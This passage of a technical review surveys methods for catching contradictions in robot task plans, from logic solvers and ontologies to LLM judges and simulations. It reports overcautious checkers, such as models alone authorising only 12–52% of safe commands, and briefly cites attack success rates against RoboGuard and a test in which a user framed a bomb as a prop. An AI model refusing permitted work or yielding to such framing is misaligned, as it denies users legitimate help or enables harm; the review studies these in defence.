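Let b be the bowl, and let a subscript show how many steps of the plan have been completed. For example, in₂(b) means that the bowl is in the microwave after step 2. → means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Proving the conflict over material requires five statements.

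| Label | Statement | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | steel(b) | The bowl is steel | Instruction |
| B | steel(x) → metal(x) | Anything steel is metal | General knowledge |
| C | in₂(b) | The bowl is in the microwave after step 2 | Effect of step 2 |
| D | run₃ | Step 3 runs the microwave | Plan |
| E | run₃ ∧ in₂(x) → ¬metal(x) | Nothing in the running microwave is metal | Safety rule |

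A and B imply metal(b), while C, D and E imply ¬metal(b). No situation satisfies both, so the set is *unsatisfiable*, which proves that the plan contradicts itself.

The proof needs all five statements. Without A, the bowl could be ceramic, and without D, it could sit safely in a microwave that never runs. Only C and D come from the plan, so a repair has to change one of them. Statement A has no time number because being steel is a fixed property. The same proof therefore works wherever the heating step comes in the plan.

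### Does a hot bowl stay hot?

The temperature conflict seems just as obvious, but a solver won't find it from the obvious statements. Two of them are new:

- F: run₃ ∧ in₂(x) → hot₃(x). Running the microwave makes its contents hot.
- G: ¬hot₄(b). The bowl must not be hot after step 4, because step 5 hands it over.

C, D and F imply hot₃(b), so the bowl is hot after step 3. G requires it not to be hot after step 4. The solver treats hot₃(b) and hot₄(b) as separate statements, so one can be true while the other is false. It therefore reports that the plan is consistent, even though the bowl would not cool in the few seconds the robot takes to lift it out.

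The checker also needs these:

- H: hot₃(b) ∧ ¬cool₄(b) → hot₄(b). If the bowl is hot after step 3 and step 4 doesn't cool it, it is still hot after step 4.
- I: ¬cool₄(b). Taking the bowl out of the microwave doesn't cool it.

Now hot₃(b) leads to hot₄(b), which contradicts G. A statement like H is called a *frame axiom*. STRIPS has this assumption built in, and so does a checker that simulates the plan one state at a time. A programmer using a general-purpose solver has to write frame axioms for every property that can change.

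Of course, H isn't true for long, because a hot bowl eventually cools by itself. An SMT solver can handle this with arithmetic. Suppose the bowl comes out at 75 °C, is comfortable to hold at 45 °C or below, and loses between 1 and 3 °C per minute. (These numbers are invented, and real cooling slows down as the bowl approaches room temperature.) After m minutes, its temperature T satisfies

75 − 3m ≤ T ≤ 75 − m.

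If the robot hands over the bowl after less than 10 minutes, T must be above 45 °C even at the fastest cooling rate, so the plan contradicts itself. After 30 minutes or more, T is at most 45 °C even at the slowest rate, so the handover is safe. Between 10 and 30 minutes, the bowl could be too hot or cool enough, so the robot should measure it.

A plan can therefore be consistent without being safe. To distinguish the two, the checker has to put two questions to the solver about each precondition:

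| Can the precondition be true, given the facts? | Can it be false, given the facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The plan contradicts itself |
| Yes | No | The precondition is sure to hold |
| Yes | Yes | The facts don't settle it |

The last row also covers a bowl of unknown material. A checker that looked only for contradictions would let the robot microwave the bowl, because the facts don't rule out that it is ceramic. STRIPS would have blocked the action because it required proof that the bowl was safe to microwave.

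One check may not reveal every conflict. Given the whole plan for the leftovers, a solver might return only the unsat core about material. If the planner then substitutes a ceramic bowl, the second conflict remains, because hot food heats ceramic too. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) reports a similar case in manufacturing, in which a second unsat core appeared only after the system had repaired the first. The system's language model turns the solver's output into an explanation, for example that a required drilling depth of 2 mm is outside the machine's range of 5 to 10 mm. The explanations were fully satisfactory in three of the four test cases that had no feasible plan.

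### SafeGate

SafeGate is a six-stage checker that combines a language model with fixed rules. Obi and colleagues based it on the ISO 12100 chain from hazard to harm.

1. **Hazard analysis.** A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user, and the robot's abilities. It looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the robot would leave behind. It does this at three levels: the task itself, the surroundings and the person. For each hazard, it estimates the severity, whether the robot can prevent it, and how certain the finding is. It also lists any missing information.
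2. **Binding.** The system matches each hazard to a template that people have written, and fills in the objects from the command. It flags any hazard that has no template.
3. **Decision.** A fixed rule authorises the command, defers it or rejects it.
4. **Contract.** For an authorised command, the system collects the safety conditions from the matching templates. The planner receives them and writes a plan.
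5. **Plan verification.** Software simulates the plan and checks every state against the contract.
6. **Monitoring.** The same conditions apply while the robot moves, and any violation stops it.

The decision in the third stage follows the first of these rules that applies:

- Reject if there is a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent.
- Defer if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
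- Defer if a hazard has no template.
- Defer if critical information is missing.
- Defer if the model is unsure about a hazard of the highest severity.
- Otherwise, authorise.

Most deferrals lead to a question for the user. If a template is missing, someone has to add one.

The rule always gives the same decision for the same input, but the input comes from a language model. If the model doesn't identify the bowl as steel, no hazard or question reaches the gate, so it authorises by default.

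A contract has three kinds of condition. *Invariants* must hold in every state, *guards* must hold before a particular kind of action, and *abort conditions* describe dangers that must never occur. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_L, the verifier simulates the states s₀ to s_L. It checks the invariants and abort conditions in every state, and the guard for each action aᵢ in the state before it, sᵢ₋₁.

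Each simulated state records where objects are, which ones are hot, sharp or sealed, which doors are open, which appliances are on, and how close people are. Suppose the contract for the leftovers has a guard that an object must not be hot before it is handed over. Step 3 makes the bowl hot and step 4 leaves it hot, so the guard for step 5 fails in s₄. The verifier reports the step, the action and the condition that failed. The planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan, and if they all fail, SafeGate rejects the command.

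This verifier is the part of SafeGate that could prove a plan contradictory, because the first three stages check only the command, before a plan exists.

### SafeGate's results

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two other checkers on 230 safe, unsafe or ambiguous commands. One was SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, *SELP*, 2024), which translates an instruction into temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "visit the green room before the yellow one", and then blocks any step that would break those requirements. The other was RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025), designed to protect robots from malicious prompts. All three checkers used GPT-4o. The comparison also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by themselves, prompted for a decision.

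| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

SafeGate best balances accepting safe commands with rejecting unsafe ones. However, the benchmark tests only SafeGate's first three stages, so these figures don't measure whether the plan verifier catches contradictions. Obi and colleagues tested the later stages on a real robot but describe the results only in words.

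The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard also needs care, because neither was designed for this task. In SELP, a plan is "safe" if it obeys the user's instruction. In tests, 95.2% of its plans for a drone visiting rooms and 93.6% of its plans for a robot arm sorting coloured blocks complied. Given the instruction about the leftovers, SELP would try to ensure that the robot microwaves the steel bowl before handing it over. Obi and colleagues themselves note that SELP assumes the instruction is safe.

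RoboGuard starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model applies them to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes constraints on actions, such as staying out of a particular region. In simulated tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 92.3% to 2.3% and still allowed every safe task. Its result in the table is 39% because the three general rules don't cover the hazards in Obi and colleagues' commands.

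GPT-4o alone is a more informative comparison, because it was asked to make the same three-way decision. Like SafeGate, it authorised none of the unsafe commands, so the templates and fixed rules weren't necessary for that result. However, SafeGate authorised 93% of the safe commands, compared with 52% for GPT-4o alone. The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the templates and rules and how much from SafeGate's more structured prompt.

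SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, deferring on 13 of 46, while GPT-4o alone deferred on 42. One ambiguous command was to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, with no information about its contents. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate authorised ambiguous commands it could resolve through structured reasoning, but according to the benchmark's labels, the right response was to ask. This weakness matters for contradictions too, because missing facts about an object are a common reason for a planner to guess.

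The 0% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 100 unsafe commands. A system that wrongly authorised 3% of such commands would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Obi and colleagues also created both the benchmark and the first set of templates, so the templates may suit these commands better than they would suit requests in a real home.

In a further test in simulated homes, SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. But all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that rejected every command would have matched SafeGate's score. Ten of the tasks are still relevant here because their hazard came from combining the action, object, surroundings and person, none of which was dangerous by itself. The steel bowl in the microwave is the same kind of hazard, since each is harmless by itself.

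### Ontologies

Someone has to write down that steel is a metal and that metal isn't ceramic. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary for such knowledge. It lists classes of things, the relations between them, and the rules they obey. OWL, a standard language for ontologies, lets an author declare that two classes are *disjoint*, meaning that nothing can belong to both. In the notation of description logic, the two rules are

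Steel ⊑ Metal

Metal ⊓ Ceramic ⊑ ⊥

Suppose a reasoner has one rule that everything in the class Steel is also in Metal, and another that nothing is in both Metal and Ceramic. If the instruction puts a bowl in Steel and the robot's vision model puts it in Ceramic, the reasoner can derive a contradiction, because the bowl would have to be in both Metal and Ceramic.

One declaration can make a whole list of classes disjoint. Ten materials would otherwise need 45 rules, one for each pair. But a careless declaration creates false contradictions. Enamelled steel is steel with a layer of glass on it, so if Metal and Glass are disjoint classes of objects, the rules imply that an enamelled steel bowl can't exist. Applying the classes to the parts of the bowl instead of the whole bowl avoids this, because the bowl is then no longer both metal and glass "in the same respect", as Aristotle's condition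 requires for a contradiction.

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology for a different purpose. OntoPlan keeps an OWL description of a building and its objects, and a reasoner adds whatever follows from the recorded facts. For example, if the robot picks up a toothbrush and moves to the exercise room, the reasoner infers that the toothbrush is there too. In one scene, the reasoner expanded 2,908 recorded facts to 19,394.

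Language models then translate the user's instruction into formal goals and constraints, and a classical planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan. The planner checks the preconditions and effects of every action. It also enforces constraints that must always hold, such as keeping the home office door closed. Any action that breaks such a constraint sets a flag, and the planner accepts only plans that never set it.

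OntoPlan completed 89% of 150 household tasks. The figure fell to 31% when a single call to a language model, with the same rules and relevant facts in the prompt, replaced the planner. That comparison favours the planner, because the language model had no feedback or chance to retry. Even so, none of the 149 plans that the full system returned had a failed precondition.

However, Nam and colleagues don't describe declaring disjoint classes or testing for contradictory facts. The 16 actions move the robot, open and close things, switch appliances on and off, and pick up or place objects. In the benchmark, food counts as heated if it has been inside a closed microwave that is switched on, so a plan can succeed without any record that something became hot. OntoPlan would need rules about materials and heat, in addition to the ontology, to detect the two conflicts in the plan for the leftovers.

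OntoPlan responded well to nine of ten impossible requests by asking for clarification. When asked to put a refrigerator inside a microwave, for example, it replied that the sizes made this impractical. The tenth request was to turn on a book, and OntoPlan planned to turn on a lamp instead.

### Wrong facts and missing rules

OntoPlan failed on 17 tasks. In 16 of them, it returned a plan that ran with no failed preconditions but solved the wrong problem. In 13 of those 16, a language model had matched a phrase in the instruction to the wrong object or place. In the other three, it had left out part of the goal or a constraint.

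Other systems have the same weakness. According to *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to plan for robots, classical planners offer a principled solution if they have a correct formal description of the task. RoboGuard provably enforces its constraints, so it fails only when its language model writes the wrong ones or its map is inaccurate. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although they hadn't changed the part that enforces the constraints.

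Gong, Zhu and colleagues examined these translation errors more closely in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025). In their system, PDDLego+, a language model explores a simulated building through text. It uses PDDL to write the rules for actions and describe the current situation. A classical planner uses these to find the next actions, and the language model can try up to five times to correct each error. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PDDLego+ completed 38% of household tasks, compared with 5% when the model chose actions directly.

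Gong and colleagues then inspected 27 errors that the system had failed to fix. About a third were mistakes in syntax or typing. Another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as a rule that let the robot put down an object it wasn't holding. The rest were mistakes about the situation or the goal:

- **Invented facts.** The model recorded a wine bottle in a cabinet although it had never observed one, and although the prompt told it to write only what it saw.
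- **Dropped facts.** It overwrote its earlier description instead of adding to it, so it "forgot" rooms and explored them again.
- **Impossible goals.** It kept the goal of finding an object that the robot was already holding.

Some wrong rules cause no visible trouble. Gong and colleagues examined ten sets of rules from successful runs of a simpler game, in which the player searches rooms for a coin, and found that only three were complete. When they reused the complete sets for new games, 67% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 40% for the incomplete sets. Similarly, a robot that has served dinner safely a hundred times may lack a rule about steel bowls if nobody has asked it to microwave one.

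A forgotten fact or rule can make a checker miss a conflict, and an invented one can cause a false alarm. This is because, in classical logic, removing a statement can never create a contradiction and adding one can never resolve a contradiction. Replacing one statement with another can cause either problem.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped fact | Nothing records that the bowl is steel | The checker misses the material conflict |
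| Missing rule | Nothing forbids metal in the microwave | The checker misses the material conflict |
| Missing effect | The microwave heats the food but not the bowl | The checker misses the temperature conflict |
| Replaced fact | The steel bowl is listed as ceramic | The checker misses the material conflict |
| Invented fact | A ceramic bowl is also listed as steel | The checker rejects a sound plan |

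PDDL planners usually treat any fact that isn't listed as false. If nothing records a bowl's material, the planner treats "the bowl is metal" as false, and the microwaving step's precondition "not metal" passes. Writing the precondition as "microwave-safe" is safer, because a missing fact then blocks the step and the robot has to find out what the bowl is made of.

A language model can repair some of these errors. SELP has a model paraphrase each instruction 20 times and write ten formulas for each paraphrase. It then groups the formulas that are logically equivalent and uses the largest group. This raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the blocks. But this method removes only mistakes that vary between attempts. If a model consistently leaves out the word "steel", the formulas in the largest group will lack it too.

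Feedback from a solver also helps. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) had language models write PDDL, temporal logic or code for Z3 from descriptions in ordinary language, and found that this was difficult for them without a chance to revise. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a planner that couldn't complete a microwave task because its rules had no action for starting the microwave. A language model identified the missing action from the failure and added it, and the planner tried again.

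That repair began because the planner failed, but a missing safety rule produces no failure to investigate, since the checker approves the plan. Developers can look for such gaps by giving the checker plans they know are contradictory. For example, they could change "ceramic" to "steel" in a sound plan for a ceramic bowl and see whether the checker still approves it.

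## Can a second language model or a simulation catch what the rules miss?

Nobody can write a rule for every object in a house. A rule-based checker keeps metal out of the microwave only if someone has thought of steel bowls, enamelled mugs and plates with gold rims. One way to reduce the work of writing rules is to have a second language model read the plan, since it has learned a lot about ordinary objects from its training text. Another is to run the plan in a simulation, which works out what each step does to the objects.

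A second language model and a simulation can each catch some errors that rules miss, but neither can prove that a plan is free of contradictions. A second model often overlooks conflicts between steps that are far apart, and a simulation exposes only conflicts among the properties it models. Both also need the right facts about the objects.

### VerifyLLM

VerifyLLM, the system by Grigorev and colleagues, edits a plan that another planner has written. It works in five steps:

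1. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic, as in SELP. "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), where F means "at some point". If the formula has a syntax error, the model gets up to three more attempts.
2. Software extracts the terms of the formula, such as "heat_water".
3. For each step of the plan, a language model receives the task, these terms, the step itself, and up to five steps on either side.
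4. The model decides whether to keep the step, move it, remove it, or add a missing prerequisite.
5. The system goes through the plan again until nothing changes.

In one example, a plan for making tea has two pouring steps but no step that adds tea. VerifyLLM removes the second pouring step and adds a tea bag before the water.

The language model gets the formula's terms only as hints, and no solver compares the plan with the formula, so this is not a logical proof. The formula for tea also doesn't specify the order of events, so a plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

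Grigorev and colleagues tested VerifyLLM on 71 household instructions. They compared each plan with a reference plan and counted three kinds of error.

| Average errors per plan | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans (Llama 3.2 1B) | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| VerifyLLM using Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM using Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
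| The same, without the formula | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

With Claude, order errors fell by 43%. Leaving out the formula made little difference, so nearly all of this improvement came from the language model. The number of missing steps hardly changed. Missing steps matter more for contradictions than order errors do, since a plan to hand over a hot bowl usually lacks a step to cool it.

The order errors are hard to interpret. A step counts as an error if the reference plan has a different step in the same position, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as an error. A sound plan that differs from the reference also scores badly. The original plans came from a very small model and were so poor that the test provides little evidence about finding one hidden conflict in a good plan.

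### Conflicts outside the window

Suppose a robot fills a spray bottle with bleach at step 3 and sprays a salad from it at step 23. When VerifyLLM checks step 23, the earliest step in its prompt is step 18. Nothing in the prompt mentions bleach, so spraying the salad looks fine.

With five steps on each side, the model can compare the step it is judging only with steps up to five away. Steps six to ten apart appear in the same prompt, but only as context for a step between them. Steps 11 or more apart never appear together. Going through the plan again doesn't help unless the edits have brought the two steps closer.

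The instruction is in every prompt, so if the user says "steel bowl", the model always has the word "steel". It loses only what the plan has changed, such as the contents of the bottle.

Grigorev and colleagues tried widening the window, but it didn't consistently help. The F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 0.58 with a window of three steps to 0.65 with five, then fell to 0.54 with seven. Keeping the window small and adding a running record of each object's state to every prompt might work better.

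In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to judge a whole plan at once, together with an image of the room. It looks for risks such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. To test whether reading the whole plan helps, they made 50 pairs of safe and unsafe plans in which every step of the unsafe plan seems harmless by itself. The larger, 2-billion-parameter version classified 56% of the plans correctly when it judged each step separately and 67% when it read the whole plan. Reading the whole plan helped, but the model was still far from reliable, since guessing would give 50%.

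VerifyLLM is also limited to three kinds of error: steps in the wrong position, missing prerequisites and redundant steps. The temperature conflict in the plan for the leftovers fits the second category, because the plan lacks a cooling step. The material conflict fits none of them. Running the microwave is neither redundant nor out of place, and no extra step can make the steel bowl safe. The planner should choose a different dish, but VerifyLLM has no option for swapping an object. Even if the language model recognised the danger, the closest available repair would be to remove the heating step, which would leave the father with cold leftovers.

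### A planner and a judge

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models, a judge and a planner, instead of the formula and the window. The judge goes through a list of actions line by line, explaining what each action is for, marking those to remove, and noting any that are missing. The planner then makes the changes. They repeat this until the judge finds nothing more to change, up to a limit of five rounds.

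The test used 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset of household tasks that people carried out by controlling a simulated robot. The episodes contained 1,408 actions, and annotators had marked the mistakes. In the table, recall is the share of mistakes that the judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were justified. For the results with revision, the same model served as judge and planner.

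| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, with revision | Precision, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

All four language models found at least three times as many mistakes as the fixed rules did, although a more thorough set of rules would presumably have found more. After three rounds, the judges flagged nothing further in 96.5% of the sequences, but those sequences could still contain mistakes, since DeepSeek-R1 stopped flagging problems while about a third of the mistakes remained.

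The judges tended to miss mistakes that spanned many actions, such as picking up an object long before using it. They received the whole sequence, so a limited window can't be the only reason models miss distant conflicts.

A checker can also report a contradiction where there is none if it mistakes two objects for one. In an episode about setting a table, the robot picked up a plate, put it on the table and picked up a plate again. The judge marked the last action as a mistake, but the robot was fetching a second plate.

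Hariharan and colleagues counted contradictory actions together with other actions that should be removed, so the recall for contradictions alone is unknown. Their examples include turning off a microwave that was never on, but none involves a conflict over material or temperature.

### Does the judge share the planner's blind spots?

People made the mistakes in TEACh, so that test can't show whether a judge overlooks the same things as a language model that plans. Such overlap would let more contradictions through. Suppose 10% of a planner's plans contain a contradiction, and a judge misses 20% of contradictions in general. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, 2% of all plans get through with a contradiction. If it misses 60% of the contradictions that this planner tends to produce, 6% of all plans do.

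Good evidence from outside robotics shows that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

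A model from a different family than the planner still seems to be the better choice for a judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found that models gained most from a checker in another family and least from checking their own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from their own family. Checking helped most with mathematical and logical tasks. A judge may therefore be better at working out whether a jug is still full after four steps than at remembering that enamelware contains metal, though nobody seems to have tested this on robot plans.

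Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with this correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even stronger effect in a panel of nine leading models, where the best model alone did at least as well as the whole panel.

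However, a model can recognise some errors that it wouldn't avoid or correct as a planner, as Qwen3-32B did in CAPSafe. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this more directly by inserting the same error into either the model's own answer or the user's message. In a task about tracking shuffled objects, Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer 93% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 13% when it was in the model's own answer. So it may help to show a plan to the same model in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it.

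A language model checking a plan is probably better at catching slips than errors caused by gaps in knowledge. A model that makes a mistake often lacks the knowledge to recognise it. When Tsui gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their own errors, presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them.

Judges also miss many unsafe plans when the plans come from other models. Chen, Miao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,992 plans, half of them unsafe, and both were right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-5.5 missed about 32% of the unsafe plans and rejected 9% of the safe ones, while Claude missed about 14% and rejected 27%. PlanGuard's 2-billion-parameter model was right 87% of the time, but it had been trained on similar plans.

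Even a judge whose errors are completely independent of the planner's can't catch a mistake in the facts they both receive, such as a scene description that lists the enamelled steel bowl as ceramic.

### Running the plan in a copy of the room

*PerceptTwin*, a system by Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, builds a simulation of the room the robot is in and tries out the plan there:

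1. The robot scans the room and makes a map of the objects, with a written description, images and a 3D outline of each one.
2. Software finds a matching 3D model for each object in a library, or generates one from the images, and places it in the simulation.
3. A language model decides which of the robot's skills apply to each object, such as opening, slicing or switching on.
4. The planner writes a plan and the simulation runs it. If a step's precondition fails, the run stops and the planner receives an error message.
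5. If the plan runs to the end, a second language model compares the room before and after. It labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe, and gives a reason.
6. The planner revises the plan, with up to five rounds of feedback.

For example, a plan might have a one-armed robot pick up a mug and then open the fridge. Opening the fridge requires a free hand, so the plan contradicts itself by assuming the gripper is both full and empty. The simulation stops at that step, and the planner can reorder the plan to open the fridge first.

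Gauthier and colleagues tested three planners on five tasks that involved stacking blocks, slicing vegetables and putting them in a cooler. Each planner tried each task five times. A plan succeeded if it met the goal conditions in the simulation.

| Planner | First plan | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

The hardest task, slicing two vegetables and putting them in the cooler, took at least 17 steps. GPT-5 failed every attempt before feedback and succeeded in four out of five after it. The small models improved less, so reporting an error doesn't always get it fixed. In HEAL, too, some models kept planning with absent objects after software had named those objects.

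The judge caught dangers that the preconditions didn't cover. Seven times it flagged plans that used a knife too close to a person, although no precondition mentioned people. It also made mistakes, such as twice rejecting a tower of blocks for not being inside a box, which the task didn't require.

### A twin with rules for each object

A *semantic digital twin* is a digital copy of a place that also records what each object does and what can be done with it. In *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning*, Naeem, Melnik and Beetz (2025) built one from the object types in a household simulator. Its entry for a bottle records that the robot can pick up, fill and break the bottle, and that the bottle fills with water under a running tap.

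A language model uses these entries to write a plan. If a step fails in the simulator, software lists the untried actions that the objects allow and prompts the language model to choose a repair. The system completed all 14 test tasks, such as putting a chilled plate on the counter, but 12 steps failed along the way, across nine of the tasks.

Naeem and colleagues found these failures while carrying out the task, not in a rehearsal beforehand. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot might break the bottle before discovering the problem. The information in the twin would be more useful for preventing accidents if the robot rehearsed the whole plan before moving, as in PerceptTwin.

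Testing plans in simulation can also help real robots. *CoEnv* (2026) describes a system that tests and revises plans for several robot arms in a digital twin. It completed 77% of its real-world trials on three tasks. A system that checked for failures only during execution completed 20%, and one that carried out the first plan its simulator accepted completed 40%. These results show the value of revising a plan in simulation, but the tasks involved moving and handing over objects, so they didn't test conflicts over material or temperature.

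### Properties the simulation leaves out

PerceptTwin would probably run the plan for the leftovers without an error. Its preconditions check whether the robot's hand is free, an object is nearby and a container is open, but not an object's material, temperature or contents. The robot only has to be near the microwave with a free hand to switch it on, so the simulated microwave would run with the steel bowl inside.

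The judge might still flag the plan, but it receives only the differences between the room before and after the plan. The bowl has moved from the counter to the father's hands, and the microwave is off both times. The differences therefore don't include the bowl's material, which hasn't changed, or the fact that the microwave ran. If the instruction mentions "steel bowl" and "microwave", the judge can find the conflict there. Otherwise it would have to examine the room after every step, which Gauthier and colleagues allow for but describe as resource-intensive.

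A simulation can expose the material conflict only if it records each object's material, has the correct entry for this bowl, and includes a rule about what happens to metal in a microwave, which is the kind of rule that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Simulation has a greater advantage where general laws of physics determine the result. Suppose a plan grips an empty jug with 1.2 N per finger and then fills it with water. A simulator that calculates weight and friction will show the jug slipping, even though nobody wrote a rule about jugs. The same calculation works for vases, bottles and saucepans.

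Some systems learn to predict the results of actions instead of using written rules or physics. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) trained a model to predict how camera images would change as a robot arm moved coloured blocks. A second model then judged whether the predicted scene met the goal. In 60 trials, this check raised the share of correct plans from 93% to 100%. The first model predicts how the scene will look, so a version for kitchens might predict that a bowl will fall but not that it will be hot.

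### A simulation with the wrong facts

If the robot's map lists a full, opaque kettle as empty, the simulated robot can turn it upside down on a drying rack without spilling anything. The real robot would then pour out the water, which might be boiling. The simulation makes this mistake harder to notice because the plan appears to have passed a test.

A wrong label can mislead the judge too. In one test, Gauthier and colleagues changed the map to label a plastic toy as a bomb. The user asked the robot to put it on a laptop and activate it, and said that the bomb was only a prop. The judge went by the label and reliably rejected the plans. Going by the label is right when a user calls a hot pan cold, but it also means that if the map mislabeled a steel bowl, the judge would base its verdict on the wrong label.

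Mass is often wrong too. *SIMPACT* (2025) uses a VLM to set the physical values in a planner's simulator, and reports that some actions work in the simulation but fail on the real robot because the two behave differently. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a VLM's mass estimates from images of five objects were off by about 150 g on average. For the gripper in the jug example, that error changes the required grip force by 1.8 N per finger, more than the force needed to hold the empty jug. Giving the VLM force readings from the robot's joints didn't significantly improve its estimates, so the robot needs separate software to calculate the mass from those readings.

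The robot can also measure missing values before it builds the simulation. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) describes a robot that measures an object's mass and friction by handling it.

If measuring isn't possible, the system can simulate several possibilities. In *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a VLM estimates each property and gives a confidence level for each estimate, and the simulation draws values around the estimate. This solves the earlier problem with the opaque jug, where scoring the two assumptions separately made an impossible plan look possible. Every simulated run correctly fails, because the jug is either full and spills when the robot lays it on its side, or empty and leaves nothing to pour later.

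This works only if the range of values includes the true one. The VLM that consistently mistook a plastic cup for glass would probably be confident about it, and then nearly every run would contain a glass cup.

### Which check to use

| | Second language model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, if the relevant facts are in the prompt | Steps that can't work in the simulated room, and slips and spills if it calculates forces |
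| Misses | Many conflicts between distant steps, and some of the planner's own mistakes | Conflicts over properties or effects it doesn't model |
| Time | One model call for a whole plan, or at least one per step with VerifyLLM | From seconds per plan to an hour to build the room |

A simulation is clearly better than a language model at checking long plans, because it carries each object's state forward. If it models what containers hold, a bottle filled with bleach at step 3 still contains bleach at step 23. A language model is better with unusual objects, since it may flag a plan to microwave a plate with a gold rim. PerceptTwin uses both, but its judge would be more useful if it also received the objects' fixed properties and a record of every step.

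The time these checks take varies widely. PlanGuard checks a plan in one call to a small model, while VerifyLLM needs at least 20 calls for a plan of 20 steps. Eze and Crick's system took 24 seconds per planning call, compared with 3.4 seconds without the check. PerceptTwin took about five minutes to build a room with 30 objects from library models, and about an hour when it generated the models from images.

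A robot could scan its kitchen and build a simulation of it overnight, but the simulation would be out of date as soon as someone filled the kettle. Before each task, the robot would have to update the properties that can change, including those that its camera can't show.

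## What if the robot never writes down a plan?

A VLA usually writes no plan, so a verifier like SafeGate's would have no steps to simulate. For an arm with a gripper, the output is typically a short series of commands, each a list of seven or eight numbers that set how the arm moves and whether the gripper opens or closes. None of these numbers records that the bowl is steel or that the father's hands are bare. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Future Compatible?* that a VLA can output a plausible command without indicating whether its result is feasible or is what the user wanted.

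A checker can still compare the instruction with the camera image before the robot moves. If the user asks the robot to microwave a bowl that is steel, the checker can flag the conflict. But it checks only the request, not the movements that follow. In experiments, VLAs often carried out a different task from the one instructed, and they rarely stopped when the instruction was impossible. Training can teach them to refuse some impossible instructions with little apparent loss of performance on valid tasks, but most of the evidence comes from simulation and from faults like those in the training data.

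### Impossible instructions in familiar scenes

Hou and colleagues built ConflictVLA-Bench from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They took tasks that the arm could carry out and changed the instructions so that no execution could satisfy them, but left the scenes as they were. After checking every case by hand, they kept 1,413. Each case comes with two prompts, a standard one and one that tells the model to check the premises first, which makes 2,826 conflict tasks in four families:

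- **Instruction-internal conflicts** combine incompatible goals, actions, states or constraints in one instruction.
- **Object-grounding conflicts** name an object that isn't in the scene.
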